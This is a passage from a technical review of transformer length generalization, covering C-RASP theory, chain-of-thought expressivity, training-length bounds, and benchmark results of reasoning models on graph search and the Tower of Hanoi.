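Huang and colleagues then prove a guarantee for an idealized learner. For each n, the learner picks from the transformers with a window of n tokens that match the target function on every input of up to n/2 tokens, choosing one with nearly the lowest complexity score. The score adds up several quantities, including the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly tokens attend to distant positions because of position alone. If the target has a program in the extended language, then for every n above some threshold N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens.

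This is because the program provides a solution whose score stays bounded as n grows, so the learner never has to choose a much more complex one. Only finitely many algorithms have scores that low, and each wrong one fails on some input. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure for each wrong algorithm, only correct algorithms remain.

This learner is very different from gradient descent. It receives every possible short input, and even a two-symbol alphabet has about 2.3 quadrillion strings of length up to 50. It also finds the best-scoring weights without searching for them step by step. The theorem therefore assumes away the optimization part of P3 and addresses which of the solutions that fit the data will generalize. Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights tend to keep long-distance positional attention small, so ordinary training may share some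 of the learner's biases.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that having a program in the extended language predicts whether a transformer generalizes to longer inputs. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Of 17 regular languages, 13 have such a program, and the models generalized on those and failed on the other four. Results on eight further tasks, including copying and addition, also matched the predictions. All these tasks are in TC0, so membership in TC0 can't explain why the models succeeded on some and failed on others. But Huang and colleagues chose training settings using results on lengths up to 100, so a success shows that some setting works, not that a typical one does.

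### Chain of thought as a set of counters

In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang and colleagues extend C-RASP to chain of thought by letting the program choose the next token. They use it to simulate counter machines, which have a finite set of states and a few counters they can raise, lower and compare with zero. These machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

Each generated token stands for one step of the machine. To find a counter's value, the program counts how often each kind of step has occurred, multiplies each count by that step's effect on the counter, and adds the results. The order of the steps doesn't affect the sum, so the program never has to locate a tape head or find the latest entry in a cell.

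For parity, the counter starts at the number of a's in the input. The model writes "subtract 2" while the counter is positive and "accept" when the counter is zero. With four a's, the model writes "subtract 2" twice and then accepts. With three, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the model rejects.

Because the counters start from the number of each letter, this method ignores the order of the input. Without positional encodings, Jiang and colleagues therefore prove Turing-completeness only for three kinds of input:

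- strings of a single repeated letter
- strings whose letters come in a fixed order, such as all the a's before all the b's
- tasks where rearranging the letters doesn't change the answer

They also prove that these programs can't recognize palindromes.

For arbitrary strings, the construction adds a special relative positional encoding that gives the model access to the binary digits of the text's current length. The model writes filler tokens until those digits show where a letter occurs. For the input abb, it first extends the text to 20 tokens. In binary, 20 is 10100, and the digits after the first 0 are 100, which marks the a in first position. It then continues to 51 tokens, or 110011, where the digits after the first 0 are 011, which marks the two b's. This works for any input but is extremely slow. A string of 20 letters needs more than two million tokens before the simulation starts.

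The guarantee of Huang and colleagues, adapted to chain of thought, applies to the programs. Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognizing primes, using lengths up to 100, and tested them on lengths up to 300. When numbers were written as rows of identical letters, accuracy without positional encoding was at least 99.7 per cent at every length. With binary numbers, accuracy was 100 per cent with the special encoding, but without it accuracy was at most 0.4 per cent on every task for lengths above 100.

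### Why chain of thought may stay within TC0

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that if a C-RASP program with standard positional information and a finite alphabet decides a problem by chain of thought, the problem is in TC0, however long the chain of thought is.

The proof again divides the text in two, here between the input and the chain of thought. The chain of thought depends on the input only through a fixed number of counts. With five counts and an input of N symbols, there are only about N⁵ possible combinations, and each one determines the whole chain of thought and its answer. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the answer in a table of polynomial size.

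The two theorems can both be true, although they seem to conflict for strings of a single letter. According to Jiang and colleagues, the model can solve any computable problem on such strings, including some that take a computer an astronomical number of steps. But TC0, as the proof uses it, allows a different circuit for each input length. There is only one string of n a's, so the circuit for length n can store the answer, even if nobody could find out in practice what to store. Circuits can also store the answers for tasks where the order of the letters doesn't matter, because there are only polynomially many combinations of letter counts.

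The limit matters for ordinary strings. Evaluating a Boolean formula, such as "(true and false) or true", and tracking the order of five objects are both thought to be outside TC0. If they are, chain of thought can express both tasks, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. The special encoding of Jiang and colleagues avoids the limit because it is neither local nor periodic, and C-RASP requires one or the other.

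Kraus and colleagues prove that, for any problem outside TC0, the idealized learner keeps failing if the test length grows with the training length at a certain rate. That rate may be very high, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that generalizes from 50 tokens to 100.

### Labelled cells and logged changes

The limit also explains why the simulation by Pérez and colleagues may be hard to learn. Their transformer reads a cell by finding the latest symbol written there. This is like reporting the last symbol other than e, which C-RASP can't do. Kraus and colleagues replace this lookup with counting.

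Each cell of the Turing machine's tape has its own token, called a signpost, and every input symbol has a signpost next to it. The model can then refer to a cell by its signpost instead of by its position. At each step, the chain of thought records the machine's state, the signpost of the current cell, and any change in the cell's value, such as "1 to 0".

The model finds a cell's current symbol by comparing how often the cell has changed to each symbol with how often it has changed from that symbol. Suppose a cell starts with 1 and its log contains "1 to 0", "0 to 1", "1 to 0". Counting the starting symbol as a change to 1, the cell has changed to 1 twice and from 1 twice, and has changed to 0 twice and from 0 once. It must now contain 0, which the model can work out without identifying the last change.

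Kraus and colleagues prove that, with this format, a transformer with chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine and the idealized learner will generalize. The number of tokens grows in proportion to the input length plus the machine's running time, so the method is much faster than one based on counters. The table compares the results.

| Inputs | Positional encoding | Alphabet | Power with guaranteed length generalization |
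|---|---|---|---|
| Letter order fixed or irrelevant | none | finite | Turing-complete |
| Any string | none or standard | finite | at most TC0 |
| Any string | special relative encoding | finite | Turing-complete |
| Any string | standard | a signpost for every cell | Turing-complete |

In the last result, the vocabulary has to grow with the input. A model with a fixed vocabulary runs out of signposts on a long enough tape, so the theorem still describes a family of models with ever larger vocabularies. This is less of a problem for a given window, since Kraus and colleagues calculate that a window of N tokens needs only N/2 signposts. Training also has to start the signposts at random points in the list, so that the model is trained on ones that would otherwise appear only in long inputs.

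To test the two ideas, Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters on traces of up to 30 tokens and evaluated them on traces of up to 60.

- On parity, the model wrote an alternating series of "even" and "odd" tokens, one more than the number of 1s in the input. For 1101 it wrote "even, odd, even, odd", and the last token is the answer. This format generalized well to twice the training length, while an ordinary step-by-step format failed.
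- On Boolean formulas, adding signposts improved generalization markedly.
- On tracking five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and logging changes as well improved the results further.

Training on lengths of up to 50 gave similar results. These experiments show that gradient training can benefit from formats designed for an idealized learner. However, the results come from the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs. In the Boolean task, the signposts also follow the order in which to evaluate the formula, so adding them already solves part of the task.

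### No computable bound on the training length

The guarantee of Huang and colleagues applies above some length N₀, but their theorem doesn't say what N₀ is. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, by Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, shows that no general formula for N₀ can exist.

Suppose some C-RASP program of at most a given size computes the target. There are only finitely many programs of that size or smaller, and any two that compute different functions disagree on some string. So there is a length L such that every such pair disagrees on some string of at most L symbols. Anyone who knew L could list the programs, pick one that is correct on every string of up to L symbols, and be certain that it is correct on all longer strings too.

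Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute L, or any upper bound on it, from the size of the program, even at depth two. With such a bound, we could determine whether a program accepts at least one string by trying every string up to that length. No algorithm can do this for every program, because it could then also decide whether any polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which is proven to be impossible.

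The number of x's in a string can stand for the value of a variable x. The string for 2 × 3 = 6 has two x's followed by three copies of the block zzyZZY, which gives two x's, three y's and six z's. A C-RASP program can check this pattern by counting. At every y, the number of z's so far must exceed the number of Z's by the number of x's, and at every Y the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. The program for a whole equation accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution.

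This result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues. Their learner eventually settles on correct solutions for each target, but nobody can calculate in general when that has happened. Like the probability-zero theorem, the result concerns perfect correctness at every length, and it is also about the worst case. Earlier work by Chen and co-workers showed that a program of depth one, such as the majority test, needs only fairly short strings.

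A computable bound on training length does exist for C-RASP₊, a fragment of the language that can compare counts with fixed numbers but not with each other. It can express "at least five a's" but not "more a's than b's". Yang and colleagues prove that it has the same power as transformers that round to a fixed precision even inside attention. For this fragment, training strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program are enough, and sometimes necessary. For example, the program "exactly 1,000,000 a's" is small because the number takes only 20 bits to write, but the learner must see a string with at least a million letters to distinguish it from a program that rejects everything.

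### Fewer examples through compression

Training on every string of up to exponential length would require a doubly exponential number of examples. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to an exponential number. It proves that if two C-RASP₊ programs differ at all, they differ on some string with a short description, such as "a, repeated a million times, then b", so the training set needs only strings of this kind. The same holds for C-RASP programs of depth one. The strings may still be very long.

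Parity has no C-RASP program, but parity restricted to strings with at most k a's does, because the program can list the permitted counts one by one. Transformers should therefore generalize on the restricted task, but in experiments they fail even at k = 50. The new bound may also explain this failure.

Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the program for restricted parity grows with k, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. A program for the counting task "more than k a's" only has to contain the number k, so its size grows with log k and the bound is polynomial in k. If the program sizes were exactly k and log₂ k, the bounds at k = 50 would be about 10¹⁵ examples for restricted parity and 50 for the counting task. In their experiments, transformers generalized much better on the counting task than on restricted parity.

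This explanation is plausible but incomplete. An upper bound shows how many examples are enough, so a large bound doesn't prove that training needs that many. The sensitivity of parity, which Hahn and Rofin studied, may also contribute to the failures. Still, the analysis brings the C-RASP prediction closer to the original conjecture of Zhou and colleagues, which required that a program exist and that it be short.

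### A few long strings or many short ones

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study how the length and number of training examples trade off for transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings. As such a model reads a string, it passes through a series of internal states and can never return to one it has left. The same is true of a machine that runs two such transformers side by side and compares their outputs. This machine can change state only a limited number of times, so if the two transformers agree on all strings up to some length C, they agree on all strings. C depends on the size and precision of the models and on the alphabet.

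Random training strings are useful if they are long enough to take the machine through all its changes. With an alphabet of s letters, each new letter has a chance of at least 1/s of causing the next change. For N random strings of up to K letters, Henry and colleagues prove that the error rate on longer random strings is at most

constant / (N · a(K)),

where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with a success rate of 1/s.

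For example, suppose the alphabet has two letters and C = 15. If strings have at most 15 letters, a(K) is 1 in 32,768. It rises to about 0.02 with a maximum of 20 letters and to 0.57 with a maximum of 30. Doubling the maximum length from 15 to 30 therefore reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of nearly 19,000. Raising it beyond 30 can't halve the number again, because a(K) can't exceed 1. If the maximum is below 15, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many strings are used.

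In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on longer strings also worked better than training on a larger number of short strings with the same total number of tokens. This fits a 2021 result they cite, in which Nogueira and co-workers found that models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, but training on 30-digit numbers carried over to 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain point, more examples made little difference.

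Henry and colleagues' theorem still doesn't cover gradient descent. One of their learners draws weights at random until they fit the data, as in the sample bounds of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, and the other accepts any weights that fit. The theorem also bounds only the average error on random strings. In a long random string, the machine has almost certainly made all its changes early, so the extra length adds little difficulty. A model could meet the bound and still fail on a thousand a's followed by a single b, just as a model can pass a test on random sums without being able to handle a long carry.

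## Graph and algorithm tests on large language models

Most of the models discussed so far started from random weights and trained on a single task. A large language model has almost certainly read many descriptions of breadth-first search, and many programs for it, before anyone tests it on a graph. After this pretraining, reasoning models also train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a long chain of thought and an answer, a program checks the answer, and the update makes chains that led to correct answers more likely, so nobody has to supply the steps. The proof by Abbe and colleagues that training on final answers alone can fail doesn't cover such pretrained models.

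### Long searches

Reasoning models now correctly answer almost all graph connectivity questions on older benchmarks. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) retested the hard connectivity questions from NLGraph, a 2023 benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a correct path for 99 per cent of them and DeepSeek-R1 for 96 per cent. The best model in the original tests scored 83 per cent, and it only had to say whether a path existed. But NLGraph's graphs have so many edges that finding the right first move takes fewer than two rounds of breadth-first search on average.

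Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore built graphs with a chosen lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to tell which neighbour of the start leads to the goal. With the edges 5→3, 5→4, 3→6 and 4→1, a search from 5 to 6 has a lookahead of 2. The first round reaches only 3 and 4, and the second reaches 6 through 3. Lookahead ranged from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 edges leaving the start. A path always existed, and the models had to write it out without tools.

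Every model's accuracy fell abruptly to almost zero as the lookahead grew. For the reasoning models, this happened at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when more edges left the start. DeepSeek-R1 stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than V3, the model it was built from, so the extra training raised the limit without removing it. Rameshkumar and colleagues could afford to test the full o3 model only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it found 10 per cent of the paths when two edges left the start and none when there were more. All these models are now well over a year old.

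The models also failed on long chains, where each node has only one successor and there are no branches to search. But when the prompt listed the edges in path order, every model was nearly perfect. The answer is just as long in both cases, so its length can't explain the failures. The difficulty seems to be finding the next edge in a long shuffled list.

DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought support this. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 in which the model wrongly reported that no path existed, all from problems with a lookahead of at least 300. In 15 of them, the model overlooked an edge in the middle of the search, and in the other five it missed one of the edges leaving the start. It then continued correctly along the wrong branch. We wouldn't expect this kind of mistake from a model that relied on something like the degree rule.

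Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning models don't generalize beyond the complexity typical of their training examples. Their evidence about the training examples is indirect, because they had no access to the models' training data. They instead measured lookahead in large real-world graphs and found that values of 100 or more are rare.

### The same graph in a longer text

Larger graphs need more steps and also take more text to describe. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two factors in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*. They began with nine tasks on 2,700 graphs of 8 to 160 nodes, taken from real networks, and ran each model on every problem several times.

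Three of the tasks require search, such as finding a graph's diameter or counting the nodes within k steps of a given node. On these tasks, a majority vote over Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking's attempts was correct for 96 per cent of problems with 31 to 50 nodes, 89 per cent with 51 to 80, 52 per cent with 81 to 120, and 28 per cent with 121 to 160.

They then kept the graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened the node names. The task was to find the three mutually connected nodes with the largest total weight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 100 per cent of the problems when the descriptions averaged 4,000 tokens and 22 per cent when they averaged 64,000. The smaller GPT-oss-120B fell from 68 to 10 per cent. An algorithm for this task takes the same number of steps however long the node names are, so the lack of an algorithm can't explain the decline. But longer names make every written step longer,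 so the models may have made more lookup errors or run short of tokens.

How a prompt describes a graph may also affect accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found similar accuracy with four formats, including edge lists and tables. *Colorful Talks with Graphs* (2026) reports that accuracy on shortest path and maximum flow fell as graphs grew from 50 to 100 nodes with every encoding tested, but fell less with encodings that add information about each node's surroundings. *GraphDC* (2026) instead divides the graph among several agents. On small graphs, single models did about as well as GraphDC, and sometimes slightly better on connectivity.

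### Models released in 2026

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight models released between February and September 2026. Each prompt was up to 200,000 tokens long and described scientific papers and their references, mixed with distracting text. The papers were too recent for the models to have seen in training. One question was whether two given papers were linked by a chain of citations, each followed in either direction. The papers in the prompt formed two separate groups of 100 to 250 each, so the answer was "yes" if both given papers were in the same group. The models had no tools, and the main tests used a low reasoning-effort setting.

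The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. The columns show how many papers the chain contained, including both ends. When the answer was "no", each group contained a chain of that length.

| Model | 4 papers | 8 papers | 16 papers | 32 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 89.3 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 96.4 | 57.5 | 53.5 |
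| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.1 | 71.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Each column covers only 28 to 43 questions, so small differences mean little, but the overall decline is clear. At 32 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always answered "no", so it got all 22 "no" questions right but only one of the 21 "yes" questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash was biased towards "yes", getting all 21 "yes" questions right and only eight of the 22 "no" questions.

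These chains are much shorter than the searches DeepSeek-R1 could handle, but that doesn't mean the newer models are worse at search. They had to find each link among paper titles in a very long text, and they did so at low effort.

Tran and Saparov suspected that some models stop searching too early, so they tried multiple-choice questions in which exactly one of four papers was reachable. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper version of the model, got 68 per cent right. When they added a fifth option, that none of the papers was reachable, its score fell to 14 per cent. It chose this option, which was never correct, in 85 of 100 questions and wrote about half as many tokens. Qwen3.5-35B behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.8 Flash still got 97 per cent right.

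Raising the effort setting from low to high improved GPT-5.6 Luna's score across all the tasks from 38 to 48 per cent, but the model used eight times as many output tokens. It made no reliable difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash or Qwen3.5-35B. Tran and Saparov didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol at higher effort, so its results at 16 and 32 papers may understate what it can do.

Counting every paper reachable from a given one was harder still, and half the models never got the number right. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, but its accuracy fell from 79 per cent for groups of 100 papers to 25 per cent for groups of 250.

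### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A similar collapse on puzzles led to a public dispute in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and the thinking models from Anthropic and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens.

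The models' accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail with eight, which take 255. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also started to use fewer tokens for thinking, although most of their budget remained. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence that the models don't develop general problem-solving abilities.

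*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. One objection is that a puzzle about pairs of people crossing a river has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three, yet the tests counted every answer as a failure. This invalidates those results, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

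Lawsen also argued that the models hit limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes 40,950 tokens, which fits within the limit, but the solution for 13 takes 81,910, which doesn't. The solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that most of the models collapsed well before the limit. He suggested that they chose to stop early. In a rerun by a Twitter user, one model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

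Stopping early can explain incomplete lists of moves, but not wrong moves. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error around move 100, a tenth of the way through the solution. The later graph tests by Rameshkumar and colleagues also weaken the objection, because the number of steps in their task grows linearly with graph size, not exponentially, and the reasoning models rarely reached a length limit.

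Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, and they used fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the full solution would take 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that the models knew a correct procedure. It doesn't show that they could carry it out move by move.

### Small errors over many steps

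A model that has learned an algorithm may still fail on large inputs because it makes occasional mistakes. If each step is right with probability p and the model never corrects its mistakes, the chance that all T steps are right is pᵀ. For p = 0.999, that chance is about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
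| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In the first two rows, the success rate falls from about 90 per cent to almost zero as the number of steps grows a hundredfold. This fall looks sudden if an experimenter doubles the problem size each time, so a sudden collapse is poor evidence that a model has no algorithm.

However, a fixed error rate doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results well. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate with eight disks was 5 per cent, its accuracy over the 255 moves would be about 98.8 per cent per move. It should then have solved only about 69 per cent of the puzzles with five disks, but it solved nearly all of them. With a fixed rate, the first mistake should also come at about the same point however many disks there are, but with 12 disks it came before move 50, earlier than with ten.

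The error rate probably rises with problem size. The tests with longer node names support this, since accuracy fell even though the graphs stayed the same size. But the model may also have stopped following the algorithm and produced guesses on longer puzzles.

If a model repaired 30 per cent of its mistakes, the 37 per cent in the example would rise to about 50. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found that on most tasks, fewer than 30 per cent of the models' checks of their own work found an earlier error. We can't infer from this what share of errors the checks caught, because a check that found nothing may have had no error to find.

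### Telling the causes of failure apart

A model might fail on a large problem because it hasn't learned an algorithm for it, makes mistakes carrying one out, or runs out of tokens. These causes can produce the same accuracy curve, so researchers need other measurements to tell them apart.

The token budget is the easiest to check because the software that runs a model records whether the model finished its answer or reached the limit, and an experimenter can raise the limit and try again. Rameshkumar and colleagues used these records to rule out the limit as the main cause for reasoning models. A model that stops before reaching the limit needs a different test, such as adding or removing a way to avoid the work, as the fifth option did in the multiple-choice questions.

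An experimenter can detect execution errors by finding the first wrong step in the chain of thought and checking whether the later steps would be right if that step were correct. DeepSeek-R1's searches often passed this test. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues had o3-mini label the errors in wrong answers, and postgraduate students checked some of the labels. On search tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate was 35.3 per cent for errors in carrying out an algorithm and 5.5 per cent for choosing the wrong algorithm. These labels describe what the model wrote, which may not match its internal computation.

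Repeated attempts also help distinguish random slips from a wrong rule, because slips should vary between attempts, while a wrong rule should tend to give the same wrong answer. On the search problems with 121 to 160 nodes, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking got at least one attempt right on 52 per cent of problems, compared with 28 per cent by majority vote. This fits random slips better than a wrong rule, though some correct answers may be lucky guesses, since they are often small numbers. The agent experiment on arithmetic by Qiao and colleagues suggests another test. If a model does much better when each step gets its own short prompt, it had probably learned the procedure but had trouble carrying it out.

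The best test for a missing algorithm is a small but unusual input. Someone who suspects that a model uses the degree rule can test it on two separate triangles. That graph has only six nodes, so neither a tight token budget nor a small error per step could explain a consistently wrong answer. Tests that only increase the problem's size can't rule out those explanations.

A model may also switch methods as problems grow. Rameshkumar and colleagues turned their graphs into lists of facts such as "if someone is A, they are B" and asked models for the next step in a proof. At large lookaheads, some models did about as well as guessing, with half their answers right when there were two possible steps and a quarter when there were four. The same models did much better on short proofs, so a model's failure on large problems doesn't show what method it uses on small ones.

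### Heuristics for arithmetic

Those tests rely on a model's answers and written steps, whereas *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) looks inside pretrained language models. It argues that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each respond to a pattern in the numbers, rather than with a single algorithm such as column addition.

For example, one neuron in layer 30 of a model most strongly favours the answers "5", "005" and "05". The paper links it to two heuristics, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6. Such a neuron can't add, but several together could single out an answer. If one favours results between 80 and 90 and another favours results ending in 5, 85 is the only result that both favour.

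This is evidence that a network can add correctly without having learned the textbook method. It applies to answers that a model gives directly, without written steps. A model that writes out a long addition could use heuristics to add each pair of digits and still follow the column method, because the written steps record the carries. It would then be following an algorithm whose individual steps are slightly unreliable, which is one possible source of the small error per step.

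### Models that write and run programs

Many current models can run code, which removes most of the steps where they make mistakes. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues told three models to write a program for each problem and execute it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by majority vote on graphs with 121 to 160 nodes. In the minimum spanning tree task, the model must connect all the nodes using edges with the lowest total weight.

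| Task | Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes within k steps | Qwen3-32B | 10.0 | 96.7 |
| Nodes within k steps | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| Nodes within k steps | GPT-5 mini | 13.3 | 100.0 |
| Minimum spanning tree | Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Minimum spanning tree | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Minimum spanning tree | GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The models could therefore specify a correct algorithm for problems they almost always got wrong without running code. A breadth-first search program is the same length for ten nodes as for ten thousand, so it doesn't get harder to write as the graph grows. The interpreter then carries out the steps without missing any edges.

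Such a model has learned to turn a description of a problem into a correct program. This is useful, and it may be all that matters to someone who only needs the answer. But it isn't the ability described in P3, because the network's weights don't carry out the search. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues left code out of their main tests for a similar reason.

A correct program also does not show how the model produced it. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and the minimum spanning tree problem appear in many textbooks and code repositories, so a model could reproduce one from memory. A better test would change the rules, for instance by forbidding direct moves between two of the three pegs. The standard program would then make illegal moves, and the model would have to work out a new one.
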